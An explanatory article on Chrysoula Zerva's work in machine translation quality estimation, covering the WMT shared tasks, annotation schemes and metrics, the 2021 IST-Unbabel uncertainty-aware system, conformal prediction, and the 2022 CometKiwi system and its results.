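# Chrysoula Zerva's work on machine translation quality estimation: the IST-Unbabel systems and the WMT shared tasks

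## Quality estimation and Zerva's part in it

Quality estimation (QE) is the task of predicting how good a machine translation is from the source text and the translation alone. Most automatic ways of scoring a translation also need a reference, a human translation of the same source to compare with the machine's version. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly QE competition, called a shared task, in which every team runs its system on the same hidden test data. The 2022 competition was the eleventh. Chrysoula Zerva, a computer scientist at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST) in Lisbon, has competed in a team that IST formed with the translation company Unbabel, and has also been one of the organisers.

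Test sets have reference translations because somebody paid a translator to write them. When a hospital or a web shop runs a translation system on new text, no reference exists. A score that depends on a reference can help a developer choose between two systems, but it can't help anyone decide whether to trust a new translation. In *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022) therefore define the goal as estimating quality "at run-time".

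The operator uses the score to decide what happens to the translation next. In the simplest arrangement, the operator picks two cut-offs. Sentences that score above the upper one go straight to the reader, sentences below the lower one are rejected, and a human editor checks the rest. Raising the upper cut-off means fewer bad sentences reach readers unchecked, but the operator pays editors to read more sentences that were already fine.

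In an invented example, a hospital leaflet contains the line "Do not take this tablet with alcohol", and a translation system turns it into German as "Nehmen Sie diese Tablette mit Alkohol ein", omitting "nicht" (not) before "mit" (with). The German is fluent and grammatical, and all seven of its words belong in the correct translation, but it means "Take this tablet with alcohol". If a QE system scores it above the upper cut-off, the translation reaches the patient without human review.

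### What human annotators record

QE systems learn from translations that people have already judged, so what they learn depends heavily on how those people record their judgements. The WMT data contain four kinds of label, and the missing "nicht" looks different in each.

Direct assessment (DA) is a score from 0 to 100 for the whole sentence. In the 2022 data at least three annotators scored each translation, comparing it with the source and not with a reference. Their guidelines divided the scale into bands:

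| DA score | What the guidelines describe |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | an incorrect translation |
| 11–29 | a few correct keywords, but a different overall meaning |
| 30–50 | major mistakes |
| 51–69 | understandable, overall meaning conveyed, with typos or grammatical errors |
| 70–90 | meaning closely preserved |
| 91–100 | a perfect translation |

The tablet sentence doesn't clearly fit any of these bands. Its meaning is the opposite of the source's, which suggests the 11–29 band, but all its keywords are correct. One annotator might give it 20 and another 45, and both could defend their scores. An annotator who reads too fast and fills in the missing word without noticing might give it 95.

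Annotators also differ in how generous they are, so the organisers standardise each person's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average). Suppose two people both give the tablet sentence 35. The score becomes −3 for an annotator whose scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 15, and −1 for a harsher one whose scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 25. A QE system has to predict these standardised scores.

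HTER is based on corrections instead of scores. An editor makes the fewest changes needed to turn the machine's output into a correct translation, and HTER is the share of the text that had to change. Here the editor inserts one word, giving a corrected sentence of eight words, so HTER is 1/8, or 0.125. That is already low, and the same omission in a 25-word sentence would give 0.04. HTER is a fair measure of how much work the editor had to do, but it understates the harm of a missing "nicht", which is trivial to restore. The 2022 organisers supplied HTER scores as extra data and did not ask anyone to predict them.

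Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) handles the example best. An expert highlights each error in the text and gives it a type, such as omission, mistranslation or grammar, and a severity of minor, major or critical. Each severity has a weight, and the weights combine into a score for the sentence. With illustrative weights of 1, 5 and 10, one critical omission gives a penalty of 10 points, while three clumsy phrases in an otherwise harmless sentence give a penalty of 3. Higher scores mean worse translations in the original scheme, so the organisers reversed them to match DA before standardising them. The score can depend heavily on one person's judgement. For the 2022 development and test sets, the organisers asked a single expert translator per language pair to mark the errors. If that expert had marked the missing "nicht" as major instead of critical, the penalty would have halved.

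Word tags are the simplest label. Every word of the translation is tagged OK or BAD. A missing word can't carry a tag, so the 2022 task tagged the word immediately to the right of the gap as BAD. In the tablet sentence that word is "mit", which is correct, so an editor who sees it highlighted still has to work out that the error is just before it. If the gap comes at the end of the sentence, an added end marker takes the tag. The tags come either from comparing the translation with the editor's corrected version or from the spans that an MQM expert highlighted. They show where an error is but not how serious it is, since errors of any severity are tagged BAD.

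### How the competition ranks systems

For sentence scores the 2022 organisers used two measures of correlation between a system's predictions and the human scores. Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, replaces each number by its rank, from best sentence to worst, and measures how well the two orderings agree. When there are no ties it is

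ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of sentences and d is the difference between a sentence's predicted rank and its human rank. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Spearman decided the 2022 ranking; the organisers reported Pearson alongside it, together with two measures of the average size of the error.

A high correlation means that a system orders many sentences well, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is ranked correctly. Suppose the tablet sentence is the worst translation in a test set of 1,000 sentences, the size of most of the DA test sets in 2022. A system puts the other 999 in exactly the right order but ranks the tablet sentence as the best. That sentence is 999 places out and each of the others is out by one, so Σd² is 999² + 999, or 999,000, and ρ is about 0.994. The system would release the worst translation in the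 set despite its nearly perfect correlation.

Correlation also doesn't show where to set the cut-offs. If a system adds the same amount to every score, r and ρ stay the same, but more sentences score above the cut-off for release. Standardised targets make the choice harder, because a predicted score of 0.8 means roughly "better than the average translation these annotators saw", and whether that is good enough for a hospital leaflet depends on how good the average was. An operator would have to find the right cut-off separately, by checking scores against human judgements of the kind of text the system will be used on.

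Human annotators can disagree considerably about translation quality, even when they have the same training and guidelines. Zerva and colleagues trained native speakers to give DA scores to 1,010 sentences translated from English into Yoruba and to highlight the wrong words. The annotators' sentence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.487 with one another. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.380 on which words were wrong. This disagreement carries over to systems that predict such scores.

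Word tags need a different measure, because most words are fine. If 100 words in 1,000 are BAD, a system that tags everything OK is right 90% of the time and useless. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is built to expose this. Write TP for BAD words correctly flagged, TN for OK words correctly left alone, FP for false alarms and FN for misses. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

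A perfect tagger has an MCC of 1, and chance-level tagging scores 0. For a system that tags everything OK, the fraction is 0/0, which by convention also counts as 0. If a better system flags 100 words and 60 of them are BAD, it tags 920 of the 1,000 words correctly, only 20 more than the all-OK system, but its MCC is about 0.56. Like the sentence measures, MCC describes performance over the whole test set. It doesn't reflect how serious the missed errors are, so the 40 BAD words the system missed could all be misplaced commas, or they could include the "mit" in the tablet sentence.

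### The design behind the IST-Unbabel systems

Both IST-Unbabel systems use a predictor-estimator design. The predictor is a large language model already trained on text in many languages. It takes in the source sentence and the translation together and turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers that reflects the word's context in both. The estimator is a much smaller network that takes these lists as input. To score a sentence, it condenses the lists into one and computes a single number from it. To tag words, it processes each word's list separately and outputs the probability that the word is BAD. Training adjusts the networks to bring their predictions closer to the labels people have given to many thousands of translations.

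The system has no explicit rule such as "every negation in the source must appear in the output". It catches the missing "nicht" only if the predictor's numbers differ enough from those for a correct translation and the estimator has learned in training that the difference matters a lot. This can easily fail. In the 2022 report, Zerva and colleagues warn that large, high-performing QE models are often prone to systematic errors, and they mention two kinds, omitted negation and mistranslated entities such as names. For negation, a plausible cause is that the wrong translation differs from the right one by a single short word, and ordinary training data contain few cases where such a small difference ruins the translation.

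Zerva, van Stigt and colleagues (2021) built the system described in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Quality Estimation Shared Task* on the predictor-estimator framework of OpenKiwi, an open-source QE toolkit that Fábio Kepler, Jonay Trénous and colleagues released in 2019. Three of OpenKiwi's five authors, Kepler, Miguel Vera and André Martins, were also on the 2021 team. On a poster for the system, Zerva and colleagues say they added small trainable layers called adapters, extra training data from another WMT task, and several ways of estimating uncertainty.

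COMET is a neural metric that originally took the source, the translation and a human reference, and predicted the score a human would give. Later versions drop the reference, which effectively makes them QE systems. The 2022 entry, CometKiwi, combined COMET with OpenKiwi's design.

### Zerva's roles

Before working on translation, Zerva studied a related problem, identifying uncertainty in text automatically, for her doctorate at the University of Manchester, which she finished in 2019. According to her speaker biography for Instituto Superior Técnico's *Priberam Machine Learning Lunch Seminar*, she joined Instituto de Telecomunicações in Lisbon in 2021 as a postdoctoral researcher under Martins, and worked there on uncertainty, machine translation and QE. The biography also lists her as Assistant Professor in Artificial Intelligence at IST. Ciência Vitae, Portugal's national platform for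 researchers' CVs, dates the assistant professorship from August 2023 and lists her as a co-organiser of the QE task every year from 2021 to 2024.

The organisers publish a report on each round. For 2021 it was Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, who counted 1,263 submitted systems from teams at 19 institutions. All of the work is joint, and Zerva's place in it has varied:

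| Year | Work | Zerva's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | IST-Unbabel system (Zerva and colleagues) | Joint first author, with Daan van Stigt and Ricardo Rei |
| 2021 | Competition report (Specia and colleagues) | Co-author, fourth of seven |
| 2022 | CometKiwi, the IST-Unbabel system | One of four equal first authors |
| 2022 | Competition report (Zerva and colleagues) | Lead author |
| 2023 | Competition report | Second author, after Frédéric Blain |
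| 2024 | Competition report | First author and co-organiser |

In 2021 and 2022, Zerva was helping to run a competition that her own team had entered. Five of the 2022 report's twelve authors (Zerva, Rei, José de Souza, Duarte Alves and Martins) also co-wrote the CometKiwi paper. Every team submitted predictions through the same online platform, CodaLab, with the same limit of ten submissions per task and language pair, and fixed formulas turned those predictions into a ranking. That leaves little room for favouritism in the scoring, although the organisers also chose the data and the measures.

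## The 2021 IST-Unbabel system and its three kinds of uncertainty

For their 2021 entry, Zerva and colleagues combined two models, M1 and M2, that predict DA scores. Each model covers every language pair with a single set of weights. The team designed M1 to work on languages and kinds of text with few labelled examples. They used M2 to test ways of using uncertainty in the translation system, the human scores and the QE model itself.

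### The two models

M1's predictor is the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. M1 averages the vectors that the predictor produces for the words in the translation and passes the average to the estimator.

The QE training data covered only seven language pairs, and a model this large can easily overfit, learning quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new text. So the team first trained M1 on DA scores from WMT's metrics task, a competition for systems that usually score translations with the help of references. By 2020 the task had collected scores for about 770,000 translations in 30 language pairs. These scores are noisier than the QE data and all come from news, but there are far more of them. The team used such data again in 2022.

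After this first stage, the team froze XLM-RoBERTa and added adapters inside it. Training on the QE data then updated only the adapters and the estimator, which limits how much a small dataset can distort what the model had already learned. The team used one set of adapters for the whole task. With separate adapters for each language pair, a pair with no QE data would have had none.

M2 uses mBART50, a translation model for 50 languages. Its encoder processes the source, and the team forced its decoder to step through the translation under evaluation, word by word, instead of generating its own. M2 averages the decoder's numbers for those words, adds the numbers for the end-of-sentence marker, and compresses the result to 256 numbers. The team trained all of M2 on the QE data, without adapters.

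### Word probabilities from the translation system

A translation system assigns a probability to each word it writes. In 2020, Marina Fomicheva and colleagues proposed that QE systems use such numbers from inside the translation system, which are called glass-box features. M2 receives seven of these features alongside its compressed list.

Three features come from a single ordinary run: the average probability of the words, how much those probabilities vary, and the average entropy, which is high when the system spreads its probability over many possible words. The other four need dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but if it stays on afterwards, every run gives a slightly different result. The team ran the translation system 30 times this way and recorded the average probability of the translation, its variance,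 a ratio of these two numbers, and how similar the translations from different runs were. If small random changes to the network produce very different translations, the original translation is probably less reliable.

These features can miss an omission. In the tablet sentence, suppose the translation system gave six of the seven German words a probability of 0.9 but gave "mit" only 0.2, because "nicht" was more likely at that point. The average would drop from 0.9 to 0.8. In a 25-word sentence with one such word, it would drop only to 0.87. If the system gave "mit" a high probability, the single-run features would show nothing unusual.

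They also require access to the translation system. The competition's web page, *Shared Task*, lists sentence scores and word probabilities among the data that came with the 2021 test sentences. A hospital that buys translations from an online service often can't get these numbers.

### Disagreement between annotators

Three people scored each translation in the QE data, and most QE systems learn to predict the average of such scores. M2 learns to predict both a mean and a standard deviation. The team treats the standard deviation as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the data itself that a better model couldn't remove.

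To train M2 this way, they treat the human scores as one bell curve and the model's prediction as another. The training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL = log(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²) / (2s₂²) − 1/2.

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and spread of the human scores, and m₂ and s₂ are the predicted mean and spread. When both spreads equal s, the formula becomes (m₁ − m₂)²/(2s²). If the predicted mean is off by 0.3, the penalty is 0.5 when the spread is 0.3 but only 0.125 when it is 0.6. Errors are therefore penalized less on sentences where annotators disagree.

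The formula also penalises a wrong spread, and it penalises predicting half the human spread more than predicting double. If the mean is exactly right and the human spread is 0.6, the penalty is 0.81 for predicting 0.3 and 0.32 for predicting 1.2. When the mean is wrong, the penalty is lowest when the predicted spread is wider than the human spread, at s₂² = s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)². The predicted spread can therefore reflect some of the model's own error as well as the annotators' disagreement.

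Giving less weight to disputed sentences makes sense if the disagreement is noise, but sometimes annotators disagree because one of them missed an error. Suppose three people give the tablet sentence 20, 45 and 95, and each annotator's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 20. Their standardised scores are −2.5, −1.25 and 1.25, with a spread of about 1.9. If M2 predicts that spread, an error of 0.3 in the mean adds only 0.012 to the KL penalty. The sentence therefore barely affects how the model learns to predict means, although two of the three annotators noticed that something was badly wrong. The paper doesn't test whether the KL penalty makes M2 worse at catching errors of this kind.

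Three scores are also very few for estimating a spread. Even if annotators' scores followed a bell curve exactly, a standard deviation computed from three of them would be less than half the true value about 22% of the time. Training on thousands of sentences can average out some of this noise, but only if the text contains signs of which sentences people tend to disagree about.

### Repeated runs of the QE model

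Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, for example because its training data contained nothing like the sentence it is scoring. To deal with this in M2, the team left dropout on during scoring, ran the QE model several times on each sentence and averaged the results. Each run behaves like a slightly different model, so the average gives some of the benefit of combining several models without having to train them.

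The team used uncertainty to make the score more accurate, but the system still output one number per sentence and did not report how confident it was in that number. Suppose every run gives one sentence a score close to −0.2, while half the runs give another sentence −1.2 and the other half give it 0.8. Both sentences receive −0.2. An operator would want an editor to see the second sentence, but the submitted scores don't show the difference. M2 also learns to predict a spread, but the submitted score doesn't include it.

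### How much each addition helped

The team measured the additions by testing versions of each model on the 2020 test set. The figures are Pearson correlations with human DA scores, averaged over the seven language pairs:

| Version | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|
| M2, basic | 0.670 |
| M2 with KL | 0.682 |
| M2 with KL and glass-box features | 0.683 |
| M2 with KL, glass-box features and dropout averaging | 0.686 |
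| M1, basic | 0.678 |
| M1 with adapters | 0.695 |
| M1 with adapters and metrics data | 0.705 |

Together, the three uncertainty methods added 0.016 to the correlation, and about three quarters of that came from the KL penalty. The evidence is strongest for the KL penalty because it raised the correlation on all seven language pairs. Dropout averaging raised it on six, by small amounts. The glass-box features added 0.0004 on average and lowered the correlation on four pairs. The team also tried them in M1 but left them out of the entry because they "did not significantly improve performance", although they had helped in the team's 2020 system. The larger pretrained models may have already captured most of the information in these features.

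The paper reports no significance tests for these differences. On 1,000 sentences, a correlation of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.017, which is larger than the whole gain from the uncertainty methods. That figure overstates the noise in the gain, because averaging over seven language pairs and testing both versions on the same sentences removes much of it. But training with a different random seed can also shift results slightly, and the paper gives only one result per version. The KL gain is probably real, and the glass-box gain is indistinguishable from zero. The team also used this test set to choose which versions to submit, which tends to inflate the chosen versions' scores.

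Adapters and metrics data raised M1's score by 0.026, more than the uncertainty methods raised M2's. M1 reached 0.659 after training on the metrics data, before training on any QE data. At that stage it scored 0.748 on Nepali–English and 0.631 on Sinhala–English, although the paper's statistics for the metrics data list no translations from either language. This is good evidence that what the model learns about quality in some languages transfers to others.

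Adding the metrics data to the version with adapters improved the correlation but increased the average absolute error from 0.438 to 0.460. Zerva and colleagues suggest that the error rose because the two datasets' scales differ. QE scores run from about −7.5 to 3.2, and metrics scores from about −8.6 to 4.3. An operator who switched to the version with the higher correlation and kept the old cut-offs could release more bad sentences.

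### The official results

On the 2021 test data, the combined system reached an average Pearson correlation of 0.665 over eleven language pairs, against 0.541 for the organisers' baseline. Seven of the pairs also appeared in the QE training data. The other four were zero-shot, meaning that the organisers supplied no labelled QE data for them. The metrics data did include DA scores for all four:

| Zero-shot pair | IST-Unbabel | Baseline | Translations in the metrics data |
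|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.577 | 0.352 | 60,905 |
| English–Japanese | 0.355 | 0.230 | 9,573 |
| Pashto–English | 0.628 | 0.476 | 4,611 |
| Khmer–English | 0.650 | 0.562 | 4,722 |

The average lead over the baseline was 0.148 on these pairs and 0.111 on the other seven. So the system performed well without QE labels, but M1 had already been trained on human scores for the same languages. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the system would perform on a language with no human scores.

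They also don't show how much the uncertainty methods contributed. The baseline was also an OpenKiwi model, but it used the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa and learned only from the QE data. The 0.124 lead therefore mixes the effects of larger pretrained models, extra data, adapters, the uncertainty methods and combining several models. The paper gives no official score for M1 alone, so there is no way to tell what M2 added. On the 2020 test set, the full M2 beat the best M1 on only one language pair, Russian–English.

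The team entered M1 without M2 in a separate task on post-editing, where systems predicted HTER and tagged words as OK or BAD. It scored 0.597 on HTER, against a baseline of 0.502. In 2021 the gaps between words had their own tags, so the results directly test whether the system could find missing words, such as a missing "nicht". On English–German the system had an MCC of 0.466 for words in the translation and 0.183 for gaps. It scored lower on gaps than on words for all eleven language pairs, and its gap score on English–Japanese was 0.025, close to chance and below the baseline's 0.036.

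### Papers that report the uncertainty

Zerva and several of the same colleagues were also working on scores that come with a range. In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) ran COMET 100 times on each translation with dropout on, fitted a bell curve to the results and calculated a 95% interval from it. In one example, a Russian translation of "She said, 'That's not going to work'" turned the quoted words into "that's not willing to work". Human annotators gave it −0.815, while ordinary COMET gave it 0.586, well above average. The new version gave 0.149 with an interval from −0.92 to 1.22, which contains the human score and shows that the translation might be bad.

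Glushkova and colleagues also tried to find the worst 2% of English–German translations without human references, using another translation system's output as a substitute. They ranked translations by the probability that their quality fell below a threshold. As the list of flagged translations grew, they found more of the worst ones this way than by using COMET's ordinary score. The intervals have no formal guarantee, and their width was only weakly related to the size of the error. On DA scores for nine language pairs, the correlation between the dropout spread and the actual error ranged from 0.015 to 0.284.

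In *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022) trained COMET with the KL penalty and kept the predicted spread as an output. On MQM scores, this spread tracked the actual error somewhat better than dropout's uncertainty estimates did, with a correlation of 0.296 against 0.179. All their tests used references, and few sentences had scores from several annotators. They also found that dropout gave lower uncertainty for English–Russian TED talks than for news, when it should have been higher because COMET had been trained on news.

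*Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva and Martins, 2023) uses conformal prediction to add a guarantee to a model's uncertainty estimates. The method needs a calibration set of translations that people have scored and the model hasn't trained on. For each of these translations, it divides the model's actual error by its predicted uncertainty. It then finds the value that about 90% of these ratios fall below, and multiplies the uncertainty of every new translation by that value. The resulting intervals contain the human score with a probability of at least 90%, and at most 90.1% if the calibration set has 1,000 translations.

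Before correction, dropout intervals that should have contained 90% of human scores contained 24%. They had to become about eight times wider to reach 90%, which brought their average width to 2.6 on the standardised scale. At that width, a translation with a predicted score of 0.8 would have an interval from about −0.5 to 2.1, which has the right coverage but is not much help in deciding whether to release the translation.

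The guarantee holds only if the new translations are exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means they come from the same mix of text, languages and translation systems. Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, independently applied conformal prediction to QE and found that it works best when this condition holds. Zerva later worked with Dennis Ulmer and Martins on a version for text generation that relaxes the condition.

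The 2023 paper uses references in every experiment, so it doesn't directly test QE. The journal version, Zerva and Martins (2024), adds a COMET model without references, and conformal prediction brought the coverage of its intervals close to 90% too. But that model's dropout spread had a correlation of −0.11 with the actual error, so wider intervals did not indicate less accurate scores. A second model trained to predict the errors did better, with a correlation of 0.29.

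The 90% is also an average over all translations, and the misses can be concentrated among the bad ones. In the 2023 experiments, the corrected intervals contained the human score for fewer than half of the translations that people had scored below −1.5. The researchers tried to fix this by grouping the calibration translations by human score and calibrating each group separately. A new translation has no human score, so they used its predicted score to assign it to a group. Coverage for the worst translations rose but stayed far below 90%. In the 2024 version, Zerva and Martins group translations by predicted quality instead, and coverage becomes even across the groups. An operator can do the same, since the predicted score is always available. But if a QE model gives the tablet sentence 0.8, it is grouped with mostly good translations and gets an interval calibrated for them.

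## CometKiwi, the 2022 IST-Unbabel system

For the 2022 competition, the team rebuilt its predictor-estimator design inside COMET so that one network could produce both sentence scores and word tags. The components described in *COMETKIWI* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) do not include the uncertainty methods of 2021 (the KL penalty, glass-box features and dropout averaging). Other teams did use glass-box features in 2022, but Zerva and colleagues observe in the competition report that systems with such added features did worse than systems that relied more on pretraining and outside data.

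### One sentence pair through the model

In the tablet example, CometKiwi joins the German translation and the English source into one sequence and passes it to the predictor, which the paper calls the encoder. The team tried the multilingual encoders XLM-RoBERTa, InfoXLM and RemBERT. InfoXLM has 24 layers, and each layer updates the vector of every word piece using information from all the other pieces, in both languages. The vector for "mit" can therefore reflect that the English "not" has no German counterpart.

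The encoder produces a full set of vectors at every layer, and the most useful information for judging quality isn't necessarily in the last one. CometKiwi takes a weighted sum:

H = λ Σ βₗHₗ

Here Hₗ is the set of vectors from layer l, βₗ is that layer's weight, and λ is a learned scaling factor. A function called sparsemax computes the weights from learned numbers, one per layer. It subtracts the same threshold from every number and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to 1. If three layers have the numbers 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Because weights can be zero, the model can learn to ignore a layer completely. The more common softmax function would give about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, and it can never give exactly zero.

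CometKiwi computes the sentence score by passing the mixed vector of a marker at the start of the sequence through a small two-layer network. To tag words, it computes the probabilities of OK and BAD from the vector of each German word's first piece. It should give the tablet sentence a low score and tag "mit" as BAD.

Training can use both kinds of label at once, by minimising a joint loss:

L = λs·Lsent + λw·Lword

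Lsent is half the squared difference between the predicted score and the human score. If people gave the tablet sentence −1.2 and the model predicts 0.8, Lsent is 2. This loss pushes the predicted score down but doesn't indicate which word caused the problem.

Lword supplies that information. It is the average, over the words, of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct tag. If the model gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 on six OK words but only 0.1 on "mit", which is BAD, Lword is about 0.42, and most of it comes from "mit". BAD words are often rare (10% of the words in the English–Marathi training data), so the team could give them extra weight. If BAD counts three times as much as OK, Lword rises to 1.08. The factors λs and λw set the balance between the two losses. If λw is zero, the model learns from sentence scores alone.

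### Training and the gain from each step

The team first trained the model on 657,000 translations with DA scores from the metrics task, in 24 language pairs. Following a method called UniTE, they gave the model the human references included in these data as input during this stage. This was a form of data augmentation, which gets more training examples out of the same human scores. They then tuned the model on the QE data with only the source and the translation as input, as in real use.

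The organisers supplied no training data for four of the pairs with DA scores (English–Czech, English–Japanese, Khmer–English and Pashto–English), but they did release 1,000 development sentences for each. The team tuned the model on 500 of these and kept the other 500 for its own tests. The figures below are Spearman correlations on such internal test sets, averaged over twelve language pairs:

| Version | Mean Spearman |
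|---|---|
| 2021 model (M1 with adapters) | 0.598 |
| InfoXLM, pretraining on metrics data only | 0.608 |
| Tuned on QE data | 0.635 |
| With 500 examples for each new pair | 0.642 |
| With word labels as well | 0.644 |
| Ensemble of six models | 0.666 |

InfoXLM outperformed the 2021 model before it was trained on any of the QE data. The new pretraining can't explain the whole improvement, because XLM-RoBERTa reached only 0.591 with the same pretraining.

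The 500 examples raised the mean on the four new pairs from 0.529 to 0.552 and left the mean on the other eight unchanged, although English–Marathi fell from 0.574 to 0.549. Even a few hundred scored sentences can therefore help an operator who is adding a language.

The evidence for word labels is much weaker. Rei and colleagues say that joint training "yields a further boost", but the gain is 0.002, based on one result per version and about 500 sentences per pair. On English–Japanese, the correlation fell from 0.367 to 0.335. The team suspects that the word labels helped little because they come from editors' corrections, which measure something different from DA scores. Joint training helped the word tagger more. Adding sentence scores raised its mean MCC from 0.337 to 0.363 on the five pairs whose tags came from post-editing.

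The ensemble added 0.022. It averages three models built on InfoXLM, two on RemBERT and one on XLM-RoBERTa, with weights that an automatic search tuned separately for each language pair. On the five pairs that also had official DA scores, it averaged 0.579 internally and 0.605 in the competition, so there is no sign that the tuning inflated the internal results, as such tuning can.

The system runs six large models on every sentence. The team names the number of parameters and the running time as a drawback, and proposes training a smaller model to imitate the ensemble. As with the repeated runs in the 2021 system, the submitted score is only an average, so an operator can't see when the six models disagree.

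### Finding suspect words without word labels

In one of the 2022 tasks, teams had to explain quality scores by ranking the words of each translation according to how suspect they were, using a model trained only on sentence scores. This is useful because word labels cost more to collect than sentence scores, and an editor who gets only a low score has to search the whole sentence for the reason.

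CometKiwi's method multiplies two quantities from inside the encoder, an attention weight and the size of a gradient. The attention weight measures how much information from one word a layer uses when it updates another word's vector. The gradient measures how strongly the sentence score would respond to a small change in that information. A word therefore ranks high only if its information is used to update other words and the score depends on that information. An attention weight of 0.3 with a gradient of 0.1 gives 0.03, while an attention weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.9 gives 0.09. A word split into several pieces gets the sum of its pieces' values.

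Because the method uses only the size of the gradient, it can't distinguish a word that lowers the score from one that raises it. A high value means the word strongly affects the score, and the team assumes that such words are often errors.

Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. The team averaged the explanations from the five heads that did best on development data with marked errors. The full procedure therefore uses some word labels, although the model needs none in training. For Yoruba, which had no development data, the team used the heads that had most often worked well for other languages.

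Averaging heads helped more than adding gradients. With InfoXLM, replacing the team's 2021 method with the gradient method raised the mean of three accuracy measures from 0.562 to 0.563 on the DA pairs and from 0.510 to 0.524 on the MQM pairs. Averaging heads then raised these means to 0.588 and 0.563.

The organisers ranked teams by recall at top K. If annotators marked K words in a sentence as wrong, recall is the share of those words that also appear among the K words the system rated most suspect. In the tablet sentence K is 1, so recall is 1 if the system rated "mit" most suspect and 0 otherwise. HW-TSC, from Huawei, was the only other team to enter most language pairs. It flagged words that had no close match in the source.

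| Language pair | CometKiwi | HW-TSC | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.561 | 0.536 | 0.363 |
| English–Japanese | 0.466 | 0.462 | 0.336 |
| English–Marathi | 0.317 | 0.280 | 0.167 |
| Khmer–English | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.565 |
| Pashto–English | 0.672 | 0.715 | 0.614 |
| English–Russian | 0.390 | 0.313 | 0.148 |
| English–German | 0.365 | 0.252 | 0.124 |
| Chinese–English | 0.379 | 0.220 | 0.093 |
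| English–Yoruba | 0.234 | – | 0.144 |

The highest figures, for Pashto and Khmer, are the least impressive because about half the words in that data are wrong, so even a random ranking finds more than half of them. CometKiwi did far better than chance on English–German, where errors are rare, but it missed almost two thirds of the marked words.

### How large the winning margin was

Rei and colleagues report that their submissions won "by a considerable margin". Across all six DA pairs, CometKiwi's mean Spearman correlation was 0.572, compared with 0.502 for the runner-up, Naver's Papago team. CometKiwi's lead was smaller in the official results without English–Yoruba, where it scored 0.605 and the next team, Alibaba, scored 0.585.

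Yoruba was the zero-shot language of 2022, and the organisers revealed it only when they released the test data. Rei and colleagues estimated from the published averages that CometKiwi scored 0.409 on Yoruba, Papago 0.121 and the organisers' baseline 0.002. Averaged over six language pairs, the 0.288 gap between CometKiwi and Papago accounts for 0.048 of CometKiwi's 0.070 overall lead, or about two thirds.

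The choice of encoder probably explains the Yoruba result. RemBERT's pretraining text included Yoruba and XLM-RoBERTa's did not. An encoder learns little about the meaning of words in a language missing from its pretraining text, and the estimator can't make up for that. Zerva and colleagues noticed that results on Yoruba seemed to depend on whether a team's encoder had been pretrained on the language. Two of CometKiwi's six models used RemBERT, but the paper doesn't give separate Yoruba scores for each encoder, which could confirm or rule out this explanation. Choosing an encoder that covers more languages is a legitimate advantage, but the resulting gains are little evidence of how well the rest of the design works.

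On single language pairs the results were closer. The organisers tested whether the differences in sentence scores were statistically significant:

| Language pair | Human labels | CometKiwi | Best other team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | DA | 0.655 | 0.636 | Tie |
| English–Japanese | DA | 0.385 | 0.348 | Win |
| English–Marathi | DA | 0.592 | 0.604 | Tie |
| Khmer–English | DA | 0.669 | 0.657 | Win |
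| Pashto–English | DA | 0.722 | 0.697 | Win |
| English–German | MQM | 0.561 | 0.635 | Loss |
| English–Russian | MQM | 0.519 | 0.505 | Tie |
| Chinese–English | MQM | 0.348 | 0.369 | Tie |

For the MQM pairs, the team submitted an ensemble of eleven models. It had scored lower than the best single model on the internal test set (0.449 against 0.468) but higher on the competition's online leaderboard. The official test data therefore influenced the choice of model, though every other team could also try several submissions.

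On word tags, CometKiwi's mean MCC was 0.341 with Yoruba included, against 0.317 for Papago. Without Yoruba, the two teams tied, with CometKiwi at 0.361 and Papago at 0.343. Of the eight individual language pairs, CometKiwi won Pashto–English outright and tied for first on the other seven.

The claim about explanations is the weakest. Rei and colleagues reported a lead of 10 percentage points over the second-best system, based on a mean recall of 0.486 on the six DA pairs. The only other system with a score on all six was the organisers' baseline, at 0.381. Without Yoruba, CometKiwi's mean recall was 0.536 and HW-TSC's was 0.535. On the three MQM pairs, however, CometKiwi's lead over HW-TSC was large and statistically significant.

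No other 2022 entry did as well on as many languages as CometKiwi. Its lead was usually small on language pairs that strong competitors also entered.

### Filtering, choosing and training

Developers have since used CometKiwi to build translation systems, for example by filtering training data, as well as to check their output. The developers of EuroLLM, a language model for European languages, dropped sentence pairs that scored below 0.7, according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). A single threshold is questionable because the scale of the scores differs between languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes another multilingual model, found that scores from a COMET QE model varied "drastically" with the language pair, so the model's developers set a separate threshold for each. Filtering also doesn't always help. In a few-shot test in *Just Go Parallel* (2025), where the prompt includes some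 examples, a model trained on data filtered with CometKiwi translated slightly worse than one trained on everything, though it had also seen slightly less data.

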